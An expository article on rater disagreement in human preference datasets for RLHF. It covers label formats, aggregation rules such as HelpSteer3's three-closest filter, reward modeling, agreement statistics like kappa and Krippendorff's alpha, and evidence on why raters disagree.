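# Rater disagreement in human preference datasets and how the labels are combined

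## What a preference dataset records and how it is used

A preference dataset is a collection of human judgments about the answers that language models give. Each entry holds a prompt (the question or request that somebody typed), two or more candidate answers, and a verdict on which answer is better. Chatbot developers use these datasets to train and test their models. A language model at first learns only to predict the next word in a large body of text, which does not by itself make it helpful or safe, so it needs further training. When a program can check an answer, such as a sum or a piece of code, developers can train on the result of the check. No such check exists for a poem or a piece of advice, and nobody has managed to write down a formula for a good one. But people can usually tell which of two poems they prefer, even if they could not have written either. Training that starts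 from such comparisons is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Raters, whom many papers call annotators or labelers, make the comparisons. Most are contractors or crowdworkers, and they often disagree with one another. The developer needs one training signal, so it has to combine their judgments at some point between collecting them and finishing the model.

### One pair and the ways to judge it

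A preference pair is a prompt with two answers and a label for the better one. In one pair from MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One model answers in 356 words, with a numbered list of things to consider. Another says in 53 words, more or less, that it depends on the person. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives this pair as one example of raters preferring opposite answers.

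*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), uses as its running example a pair of answers to the question of who the president of South Africa is. One model names Jacob Zuma; the other names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises the user to check the latest sources. The rater preferred the Ramaphosa answer, which was also the correct one. The data file records this pair in the same form as the necklace pair, with a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. Yet a rater who picked Zuma would have made a mistake, and it is hard to say that of a rater who likes the long necklace answer. Lambert, in a textbook also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives shown, and that all of them may be wrong or all of them may be fine.

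Raters can express a judgment in several forms, and the form affects what anyone can later learn about disagreement. In a forced choice, the rater has to pick a winner. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents a forced-choice dataset, Community Alignment, with about 233,000 comparisons from 3,603 raters in five countries. In each comparison, the rater picked the best of four answers. A rater who finds the best two equally good still has to pick one, so the dataset records a preference that the rater didn't have.

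In other formats, raters can record a tie or how strongly they prefer one answer. MultiPref's raters could call a tie or mark one answer as slightly or significantly better. The five options in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) run from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Early work on Anthropic's Claude used an eight-point preference scale with no midpoint, so raters had to favor one answer.

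A third method is to score each answer separately. Raters for HelpSteer2, a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, marked each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues converted these marks into preferences, counting a gap of one point as a slight preference and a gap of two or more as a significant one. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had raters move a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The software stored the position as a number from 1 to 100 but hid the number from raters so that earlier scores would not anchor later ones. They argue for scores because a ranking can be derived from scores, but not the reverse. However, scoring is harder, raters are less consistent with themselves, and scores are difficult to compare between raters because one person's 70 may be equivalent to another's 50.

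Most of this detail never reaches the model. According to Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, almost everyone trains on pairs labeled only "chosen" and "rejected" and keeps the scores separately. A rater who mildly preferred the short necklace answer then counts as much as one who could not stand the long one.

### From the labels to a trained model

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026), a philosophical paper on the role of raters, divides the usual RLHF process into four steps. First, raters compare answers. Second, if several raters judged the same item, a rule combines their verdicts. Third, a reward model learns from the result how to score answers. Fourth, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher.

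Often only one person judges each pair, so there are no labels to combine. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced ChatGPT's forerunner InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues had a single contractor label most comparisons to save money. To get more comparisons from each session, they had the contractor rank four to nine answers and then split the ranking into pairs, so four answers gave six pairs and nine gave 36. This produced more labels without adding a second opinion. PRISM and HH, an early dataset from Anthropic, also have one rater per prompt. With one rater per pair, people would still disagree about some of the labels, but the dataset can't show it because nobody else judged the same pair. Other datasets have more raters. Community Alignment has at least ten on 2,582 of its prompts, and *Artificial Hivemind*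 (2025) collected 25 scores for each of 750 answers.

Where several raters did judge the same pair, the developer applies an aggregation rule, meaning any rule that turns several judgments into one training target. Majority vote is standard. A more elaborate rule appears in Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, NVIDIA's successor to HelpSteer2. Three to five raters place each pair on a scale from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to +3 (Response 2 is much better), with no zero, or else declare that neither response is valid. Wang and colleagues then

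- drop the pair if any rater found neither response valid;
- keep only the three labels that lie closest together;
- drop the pair if even these three differ by more than two points;
- average the three and round to the nearest whole number.

Suppose five raters give −2, −1, −1, +1 and +3. The rule keeps the first three, whose average is −1.33, and the label becomes −1, meaning Response 1 is slightly better. The final label doesn't show that two of the five raters preferred Response 2, one of them strongly. If three raters instead give −1, −1 and +1, the average rounds to 0. The pair stays in the published dataset, but Wang and colleagues leave such ties out of reward-model training. They take a large gap among the three closest labels as a sign that the task was too subjective or that raters had overlooked something, and the rule treats these two very different problems the same way.

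This filtering can also happen before a dataset is released. HelpSteer2 and MultiPref first came out with only the combined labels. Zhang and colleagues had to get the individual judgments released, including those for HelpSteer2 pairs that the original version left out because raters disagreed too much.

Next comes the reward model. Developers usually take a language model, remove its last layer and put in one that outputs a single number, the score. To get from comparisons to scores they need an assumption about how the two relate, and the common choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

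$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $r(x,A)$ is the score of answer A, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability that A wins the comparison depends only on how far A's score lies above B's. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. A score therefore has no meaning on its own, and scores of 5 and 4 give the same probability as scores of 105 and 104.

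Training looks for the scores that make the labels in the dataset most probable. For each pair, it penalizes the model by $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, which is 0.13 if the chosen answer leads by 2 and 2.13 if it trails by 2. Training also combines the raters' labels if a developer feeds in each one separately instead of taking a vote first. Contradictory labels then push the same two scores in opposite directions, and the scores settle somewhere in between. Because the formula has no term to distinguish one rater who wavers from a group in which six in ten are quite sure, a 60% probability may represent either.

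With the scores in hand, the developer trains the language model itself. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model towards higher scores. Liu and colleagues write the goal as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $y$ is an answer it writes, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before this stage. The second term measures how far the model has drifted from that copy, and $\tau$ sets the price of drifting. Without it the model tends to find answers that exploit errors in the reward model instead of answers people like.

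Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular alternative, trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) explains that DPO expresses score differences through the language model's own probabilities. An answer counts as high-scoring if the model now gives it more probability than the frozen copy does. These quantities replace the scores in the Bradley-Terry formula, so DPO still makes the same assumptions about raters.

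*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, collects no new human judgments. It takes prompts from HH, ignores HH's labels, and uses an off-the-shelf reward model for all scoring. AI models now also supply some preference data, and according to Lambert, the mix of human and AI judgments behind the latest models is unknown. A developer who uses an existing reward model or AI judgments still relies on someone's decisions about how to settle disagreements, and may not know what those decisions were.

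### The reference evaluator

After training, a developer may claim that the model's answers are better because they score higher on a reward model or win more comparisons. This evidence supports the claim only if the judgments behind the results are the right ones to use. Anyone who makes such a claim therefore assumes a reference evaluator, which is the person, group or standard whose judgment defines a good output, even if nobody has named it.

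Ouyang and colleagues were unusually frank about whose preferences shaped their model. Their labels came from about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. The researchers wrote the instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room, and OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts. All three groups influenced what the model learned to treat as good, and the researchers explicitly do not claim that any of them is the right source of preferences. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

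Coyne's paper describes three roles that raters might play. They may stand in for the developers, who cannot read every answer themselves but can overrule any label they think is mistaken. They may instead provide evidence, either about a fact (such as who is president of South Africa) or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority of their own, as a representative sample of the people the model will affect, in which case their judgment sets the standard and cannot be wrong. Whether a dissenting label counts as an error or a legitimate vote depends on which role the raters have. A developer can put off deciding this while raters agree, though even unanimous raters may be the wrong people to ask. Once raters disagree, a developer who uses a label favouring one answer sides with some of them against the rest.

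### The 60/40 pool

Real datasets mix honest disagreement with slips and fatigue, which makes it hard to see how a method handles the disagreement alone. An artificial case with one prompt, three answers (A, B and C) and a large pool of raters avoids this problem. Sixty percent of the raters rank the answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Nobody misreads or misclicks, and each rater would give the same ranking a week later. For example, A might be long and detailed, B short, and C a clumsier version of B. Raters who want detail put A first, those who want brevity put it last, and everyone prefers B to C.

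Preference datasets mostly hold pairs, so the rankings have to come apart into three comparisons:

| Comparison | Prefer the first answer | Prefer the second answer |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 40% |
| A against C | 60% | 40% |
| B against C | 100% | 0% |

Now suppose the developer can afford only one rater per pair and draws a new one at random each time. A beats B with probability 0.6, C beats A with probability 0.4, and B always beats C. In 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of cases, the three labels form a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A), even though no rater in the pool holds all three preferences. A developer who saw only those labels might well mistake the cycle for carelessness by the raters.

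Asking every rater about every pair clears up that confusion but leaves the harder problem. A is the first choice of 60% of the pool and the last choice of 40%, while B is nobody's last choice. The rankings don't show how strongly raters feel, so the 60% may only slightly prefer A to B, or may find B useless. More labels of the same kind won't change the split, because it comes from real disagreement and not from mistakes that would average out, so the developer has to decide what to do with the 40%.

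## Measuring how much raters agree

Before deciding what to do with a dissenting 40%, a developer needs to know how common such splits are. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of cases in which two raters give the same item the same label. If $n_k$ of an item's $n$ raters chose label $k$, the share of rater pairs that agree on the item is

$$P = \frac{\sum_k n_k(n_k-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

In a large pool, the probability that two random raters agree on a pair is almost exactly the sum of the squared shares of raters who prefer each option. Two random raters from the 60/40 pool both prefer A to B with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and both prefer B to A with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so they agree 52% of the time. They also agree 52% of the time on A against C, and 100% of the time on B against C, so the mean over the three pairs is 68%.

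Agreement can be lower in real datasets. Each pair in MultiPref has labels from two experts and two crowdworkers, and *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) found that the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of pairs. They still agreed more often than they would have by picking blindly and evenly, because MultiPref's raters could also call a tie, and blind picks from three labels match only a third of the time. With two labels, they would match half the time. An agreement percentage therefore means little without knowing how much agreement chance alone would produce.

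### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, makes this correction for two raters who label the same items:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_k p_k\, q_k$$

Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement, and $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the shares of items that the first and second raters labeled $k$. The term $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both raters chose labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the level of chance, and negative for agreement below that level.

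Suppose the developer of the 60/40 pool shuffles which answer comes first in each pair. Raters then choose "first" half the time, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is (0.68 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.36. One popular scale calls values from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair" and those from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate". Another calls everything below 0.40 "poor". Both sets of cut-offs are arbitrary, but people reading a paper that reported 0.36 would probably doubt the quality of its raters, even though nobody in this pool made a mistake.

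A very different pool of raters gets the same score. Suppose everyone ranks the answers A, B, C, but each rater clicks on the wrong answer in one comparison out of five. Two raters then agree when both are right (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), so agreement is again 68% and kappa is again 0.36. Agreement on individual pairs does differ (68% on each, instead of 52%, 52% and 100%), but in a real dataset some pairs are harder than others, which would also make agreement uneven. Telling the two pools apart takes other evidence about why raters disagree, such as whether the same people give the same answers when asked again.

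### Matching the statistic to the labels

Plain kappa counts every mismatch equally. This suits a forced choice between two answers, but it wastes information on a graded scale, where "slightly better" is closer to "better" than to "much worse". For such scales many papers use quadratic weighted kappa:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, E_{ij}}$$

$O_{ij}$ is the share of items that the first rater labeled $i$ and the second labeled $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance. A one-step gap between the two labels has a weight of 1, a two-step gap has a weight of 4, and a five-step gap has a weight of 25.

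Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) chose this version in *HelpSteer2-Preference* for direct comparisons that raters made alongside their HelpSteer2 scores. The comparisons use the same scale as HelpSteer3-Preference, and they wanted a disagreement between −3 and +3 to count far more than one between −1 and +1. However, −3 and −1 are two points apart, as are −1 and +1, even though both raters picked Response 1 in the first case and they picked different winners in the second. Software that counts positions in the list of labels even treats the second gap as smaller, because the scale has no zero. Since most training uses only the winner, it makes sense to also report how often raters agree on the winner.

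Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average distance between labels that different raters gave to the same item, and $D_e$ is the average distance between labels drawn at random from the whole dataset. The analyst chooses the distance: 0 or 1 for unordered categories, a distance based on ranks for ordered ones, and the squared difference for numerical scores. Alpha can be computed for any number of raters, even if some raters didn't label every item. For the 60/40 pool with shuffled answers, $D_o$ is 0.32 and $D_e$ is 0.5, so alpha is also 0.36.

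Cohen's kappa therefore suits two identifiable people who rated the same items, and alpha suits crowdwork, in which a few people out of hundreds see each pair. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) nevertheless preferred weighted kappa to alpha in *HelpSteer2* because their roughly 1,000 raters seldom had a set of items in common. This reason is slightly odd, since alpha works well with incomplete tables. With 1,000 people, the "first rater" and "second rater" in Cohen's formula are columns in the data rather than two particular people.

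Correlation is a poor substitute for any of these measures. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three raters scored the output of eight systems. Their scores correlated at 0.17 to 0.18, which the paper at first reported as low but positive agreement, but their average scores were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. Unlike correlation, alpha counts such differences as disagreement. It was 0.014 for all three raters and −0.109 for one pair whose correlation was 0.166. The raters also favored different systems, and once the analysis allowed for this, the differences between the systems' average scores were no longer statistically significant.

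An offset between raters matters if the developer trains on the raw scores, because a strict rater and a generous one then give conflicting targets. If the developer uses each person's scores only to work out which answer that person preferred, the offset cancels out, and alpha computed on the raw scores understates agreement.

### When one label dominates

Kappa depends on how common each label is, because that sets the agreement expected by chance. An extreme example is *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for when a model should use what it knows of a user's preferences, where two annotators checked the materials. They agreed 99.25% of the time on whether a preference applied to a situation, with a kappa of 0.985. On another check they agreed 97.75% of the time, but kappa was −0.010 because nearly all the judgments fell into one category and the agreement expected by chance was 97.77%. On a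 third, one annotator accepted all 200 pairs and the other accepted 199, which gives a kappa of exactly 0. Where both annotators put every item in the same category, kappa is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

These results make some sense, although they look absurd. If almost every item is acceptable, two raters who accept almost everything will agree, but their agreement doesn't show whether they would spot the same exceptions. A low kappa here means that the items could not test the raters; it doesn't show that the raters are bad.

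This affects preference pairs less if the developer shuffles the answers. Suppose the developer of the 60/40 pool instead always lists A first in both of its pairs and lists B before C. Raters then choose the first answer in 73% of judgments, which raises chance agreement to 61% and lowers kappa from 0.36 to 0.18, although the raters and their opinions are the same. Real data can be lopsided too. In MultiPref, according to Jha, labels favor the second answer by 1.78 to 1.

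Scores have the same problem when they bunch together. In the final HelpSteer2 data, weighted kappa was 0.791 for helpfulness but only 0.428 for coherence. Coherence scores averaged about 3.6 on a scale from 0 to 4, so most were near the top. This lack of variation probably explains part of the gap.

The spread of labels can also differ between the companies that supply raters. In HelpSteer3-Preference, kappa was 0.857 for the multilingual part and at least 0.894 for the others. The multilingual labels cluster around the middle of the scale, while the others peak near −2 and +2. One company supplied the multilingual raters and another supplied the rest. Wang and colleagues suspect that the second company may have trained its raters to give stronger verdicts, although the multilingual prompts may also have been easier. More extreme labels raise the disagreement expected by chance, so a company's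 training could raise kappa without reducing the actual disagreement between raters.

### Published figures

Early papers mostly reported raw agreement percentages. They include *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), a forerunner of InstructGPT, and *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which describes how Anthropic collected HH. *Safe RLHF* (2023) gives separate figures for helpfulness and safety, and *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) compares a company's own trained raters with raters from the general public. NVIDIA's papers and Zhang and colleagues use quadratic weighted kappa ($\kappa_w$), so their figures can't be compared directly with the percentages.

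| Source | How the figure was obtained | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020 | Labelers with each other, choosing between two summaries | 72% |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | InstructGPT's labelers with each other | 72.6%; 77.3% in a second group |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant*, 2022 | Anthropic researchers with crowdworkers, about 320 comparisons | about 63% |
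| *Safe RLHF*, 2023 | Crowdworkers with each other, one overall preference | 61.65% |
| Yan and colleagues, 2024 | Trained raters with public raters, 209 pairs, ties allowed | 70% |
| Jha, 2026 | Two experts on the same MultiPref pair, ties allowed | 49.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2024 | MultiPref, individual labels, ties allowed | $\kappa_w$ 0.268 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2024 | HelpSteer2, preferences derived from scores, discarded pairs included | $\kappa_w$ 0.389 |
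| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer2, 2024 | Helpfulness scores, first collection and final data | $\kappa_w$ 0.465; 0.791 |
| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer2-Preference, 2024 | Direct comparisons, before and after filtering | $\kappa_w$ 0.489; 0.878 |
| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer3-Preference, 2025 | Direct comparisons, after filtering | $\kappa_w$ 0.890 |

If chance agreement is 50%, InstructGPT's 72.6% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45 and Anthropic's 63% to about 0.26. The error-free 60/40 pool, at 0.36, falls between them. These figures don't show that OpenAI had better raters, because InstructGPT's compares labelers with one another, while Anthropic's compares them with the researchers. Screening also did not make InstructGPT's labelers more uniform. OpenAI selected the first group partly for sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups, and the second group, which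 took no such test, agreed more often.

Ties account for a lot of the variation. In the study by Yan and colleagues, the trained and public raters gave different labels to 30% of pairs but picked opposite winners in only 4.5%. In the other 25.5%, one group chose a winner and the other chose a tie. Rules for settling split votes matter even more. In Jha's analysis of MultiPref, the rate at which the experts' majority and the crowdworkers' majority named opposite winners ranged from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on the rule used when a group had no majority, which is common because each group has only two people. No rule is needed for the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. The groups named opposite winners in 9.2% of these pairs and gave different labels, counting ties, in 23.6%. Jha treats 9.2% as a minimum because these are probably the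 easier pairs.

The share of diverging pairs also depends on the definition. Zhang and colleagues call a pair diverging if its raters disagree about the winner and at least one of them has more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverge. They also counted the pairs for which some raters significantly preferred one answer and others significantly preferred the other, and found 11% in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2 therefore has less disagreement than MultiPref by the first count but more by the second.

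Any such share also grows with the number of raters. When the 60/40 pool compares A with B, two raters disagree 48% of the time, three fail to be unanimous 72% of the time, and four fail 84% of the time. With 25 raters, somebody will almost always dissent. MultiPref has four raters per pair and HelpSteer2 has three to five, which makes even their 39% and 24% hard to compare. Kappa and alpha don't have this problem because they are calculated from raters two at a time. The agreement rate also changes when a person is compared with a group's majority instead of another individual. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, single labelers matched the researchers 72% of the time, and the most common label among three of them matched 77% of the time.

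The wording of the task and the format of the label both affect agreement. Crowdworkers in *Safe RLHF* agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged the two separately, but 61.65% on a single overall preference, probably because a single question leaves each person to decide how much safety matters against helpfulness. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), panels of five people judged images both in pairs and one at a time. On the same 612 pairs, alpha was 0.373 for the direct comparisons and 0.309 for comparisons derived from the separate ratings. The gap is much larger when the ratings are not converted to comparisons, because a five-level scale offers more ways to differ than three outcomes do. All five people agreed on 42.4% of pairs but gave identical ratings to only 5.7% of images.

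Some prompts and answers are also much harder to judge than others. *Learning to summarize* reports that its researchers agreed with one another about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, which were between two summaries from the same model, and about 80% of the time on the easiest, which were between a model's summary and a person's. Agreement rose to about 95% after they discussed the comparisons, but their judgments were then no longer independent. Anthropic's researchers suspected that their 320 comparisons were a poor sample, because their reward model was several percentage points less accurate on them than on the full test set.

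### How filtering raises the figure

The largest differences in the table come from removing disagreement before measuring agreement. *HelpSteer2-Preference* documents this most clearly. The raw comparisons had a weighted kappa of 0.489. Wang and colleagues then applied the three-closest-labels rule that HelpSteer3-Preference also uses, which removed 10% of pairs and raised kappa to 0.843. Dropping the pairs whose average rounded to zero, 22% of the sample, raised it to 0.878. They conclude that removing outliers is an effective way to improve agreement, but the rule was almost certain to raise kappa because it selects labels that agree.

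If five raters from the 60/40 pool compare A with B and each records only a slight preference, at least three of their votes must match, so the three closest labels are always unanimous. Keeping only those three raises measured agreement on this pair from 52% to 100%, even though no rater has changed their mind. The unanimous label favors A in 68% of such panels and B in the other 32%.

The two filters together have a similar effect on the real scale. The rule allows a spread of at most two points, so three labels that include both a negative and a positive one can only be −1, −1, +1 or −1, +1, +1. Both averages round to zero, so the last step removes the pair. In every pair left for training, the raters whose labels were retained therefore all preferred the same response, and the gap between 0.878 and 1 reflects only differences in how strongly they preferred it. The published kappa of 0.890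 for HelpSteer3-Preference, however, includes pairs whose average rounds to zero.

For the HelpSteer2 scores, it is harder to say how much of the improvement in agreement is real. Kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 in the first collection to 0.706 and then to 0.791 in the final data. In the first step, Wang and colleagues and their contractor clarified the guidelines on unclear cases, which may well have helped raters understand the task. But they also kept only the three closest scores out of as many as five, and removed the work of raters who consistently disagreed with others. In the second step, they dropped about another 10% of the samples for wide disagreement. Altogether they excluded about half of all annotations. They set the limit for disagreement at two points partly because some differences come from personal preference rather than misunderstanding, though the rules cannot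 distinguish between the two.

The gap between MultiPref's 0.268 and HelpSteer3-Preference's 0.890 is therefore not evidence that NVIDIA's raters were three times as reliable. Agreement measured after filtering shows how consistent the remaining labels are, which is useful to someone training on them. How often people disagree about such answers also limits how accurately a model can predict a single rater's choice. Estimating that disagreement requires the agreement figure from before filtering and a count of the labels and pairs removed.

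## Finding out why raters disagree

Raters agree 68% of the time in both the 60/40 pool and the pool of careless raters who share one ranking, but a developer should treat the two pools differently. With enough labels, a majority vote would recover the careless raters' shared ranking, whereas in the 60/40 pool it would overrule 40% of the people no matter how many labels the developer bought.

A developer can tell the two cases apart by asking each rater the same questions again. Members of the 60/40 pool will repeat their answers, while careless raters will contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other, because each click is as likely to be wrong the second time as the first. But developers seldom ask the same person the same question twice when they collect preference data, so researchers have mostly had to look for the causes of disagreement in other ways.

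### What the raters disagree about

One way is to read the answers that divided people. Zhang and colleagues did this for the diverging pairs in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They drew up a list of ten causes from 100 random pairs in each dataset, and three of them then coded 50 new pairs from each to see whether they could apply the list consistently. The causes fall into four classes:

| Class | What divides the raters | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
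|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | The prompt has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Refusing on grounds of safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Refusing for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer refuses, the other complies | 5% | 4% |
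| Refusals | Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Invented facts, garbled text and other mistakes | 14% | 24% |

Raters can disagree because the task is unclear. For example, a HelpSteer2 prompt tells the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server (a database program). One model describes itself as a robust and scalable server, while the other prints the server's command prompt and waits for input. Both responses do what the user asked, depending on how the request is read. In a MultiPref pair about a recipe for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky", raters had to choose between two nonsense poems, and it is hard to see what would count as a mistake.

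Each column adds up to about 160% because one pair can have several causes, so the four style rows can't be added to get the share of pairs in which style mattered. Zhang and colleagues report that over 75% of disagreements involve matters such as length, technical level or an unclear prompt, and conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preference rather than error.

The table supports a weaker conclusion. The samples are small. Even with 100 pairs, a share of 38% has a margin of error of about ten points either way. The three coders agreed only moderately on the full set of causes for a pair (kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2), though this test is strict because one extra cause counts as a mismatch. More importantly, the coders saw the answers but not the raters' reasons. When one answer has 356 words and the other 53, length is an obvious possible cause of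 the disagreement, but a tired rater clicking at random could have produced the same labels. Most pairs of answers differ somewhere in length or format, so it would help to know how often coders find such differences in pairs on which all the raters agreed.

The choice of pairs also affects the results, because the definition of a diverging pair leaves out disagreements in which every rater leaned only slightly. Raters are probably least sure of themselves in those cases. The errors row gives the share of diverging pairs in which an error in an answer played some part, not the share of labels that are wrong. Some raters may have missed the error, while others noticed it and thought it minor.

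The taxonomy shows that raters have many things to disagree about, but not whether a rater who preferred the short answer would choose it again a week later.

Some evidence suggests that many disagreements reflect stable differences between raters. *PluriHarms* (2026) had Americans rate how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. Models that adapted to the individual rater predicted these ratings better than models of the consensus. Information about who was rating would not help if people departed from the average only through random slips. Part of the gain may come from people who rate everything high or low, but even that is a stable difference. In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues found groups of participants who had typed nearly the same prompt, including seven religious and seven non-religious people who asked whether God exists. Their preferences still differed even when the topic was the same.

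Two years later, 530 PRISM participants returned for a second study, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026). When shown what they had written in 2023 about how an AI model should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. This is slightly weaker evidence of stable preferences than it seems, because people readily agree with their own words, and a general wish for factual and polite answers doesn't settle which of two such answers is better. Participants also talked to four models, then scored and ranked the conversations. The model with the highest score also ranked first in 68.8% of trials, well above the 25% expected from guessing. But in almost a third of trials, a person's favorite changed with the form of the question, even though they were judging the same conversations in the same sitting.

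### Raters who contradict themselves

Survey researchers have known about this problem for a long time. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave almost unrelated answers. They seemed to have no opinion on the matter and to have answered anyway. Such answers are called non-attitudes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that preference datasets contain many of them, and that developers should check for this before they decide how to combine labels or fit models to individual raters. They distinguish four kinds of response:

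- A non-attitude expresses no preference at all. The rater answers because the task requires an answer.
- A constructed preference forms on the spot, from whatever feature happens to catch the rater's eye, and may come out differently next time.
- A measurement artifact comes from the task itself, for example from a confusing scale or a rater who didn't read the answer.
- A genuine preference reflects what the rater values, though it may not be fully settled.

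They looked for evidence in PRISM and PluriHarms, using cases in which one person had scored two very similar items. They called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 240 of 673 (36%) were. One PRISM participant said "Hello" to a model on three occasions, got the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" each time, and scored it 10, 50 and 100.

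These rates overstate the problem because they include pairs of items that are similar but not identical. According to the paper's appendix, 135 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical answers. In the other 71 pairs, the answers differed at least slightly, and raters are supposed to give different answers different scores. A robustness check in another appendix uses the same similarity threshold but finds 43,933 pairs instead of 683, and an inconsistency rate of 55% instead of 20%. The paper doesn't explain the gap. The larger set probably includes different models' answers to the same prompt, since each of PRISM's 8,011 conversations opens with up to four answers, giving up to about 48,000 such pairs. If so, the 55% mostly reflects raters' preference for some models' answers over others.

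The PluriHarms figure has a similar flaw. It comes from seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged one prompt more harmful than the other in four of them. About 106 of the 240 cases counted as inconsistent are gaps of more than 15 points in the direction they expected. The other three pairs, which they considered equivalent, are a better test. In those pairs, 29% of the gaps exceeded 15 points and 17% exceeded 30. One rater gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems. However, a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and the average ratings of the two reactor prompts were 80 and 65. Raters as a group therefore reacted to the wording, either because it distracted them or because they saw a difference that the researcher did not.

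To explain the inconsistencies, Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the PRISM cases to 44 in which the prompt, answer and model were all the same. They classified 25 as non-attitudes (57%), 14 as constructed preferences (32%), four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. The paper acknowledges that the results don't show how common each type is among ratings in general, because the sample includes only cases where the scores differed by at least 15 points.

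The classification also relies heavily on the topic of the exchange. If the coders couldn't think of a preference anyone could plausibly have about it, they leaned towards calling the case a non-attitude. They put all 18 greetings, thanks and similar exchanges in this category, which follows almost by definition from how they coded. In these exchanges, a rater whose finger slipped on the slider would have received the same code as a rater with no opinion.

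PRISM's interface suggests another explanation for the jumps. Participants saw up to four answers to their opening prompt side by side and scored each with a slider. They may well have scored the answers relative to each other. A plain greeting could then get 100 next to three worse replies and 10 next to three better ones, even if the rater's opinion of it never changed. Ghafouri and colleagues did not match the cases on the other answers or on the earlier conversation. After the opening turn, PRISM shows two answers from the same model, so identical replies can even appear on one screen, where a difference between their scores is not a change over time. A 15-point gap is weak evidence that a preference label would flip, because the rater's choice between the answers stays the same if all the scores on a screen move together.

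When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the more inconsistent raters from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. But they measured inconsistency differently here. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and compared how much each rater's scores varied within a theme with how much they varied in random groups of that rater's scores. Nobody rated the same prompt twice. This measure counts raters as inconsistent if they give 5 to a harmless question about privacy and 90 to a dangerous one, but as consistent if they give every privacy question 80.

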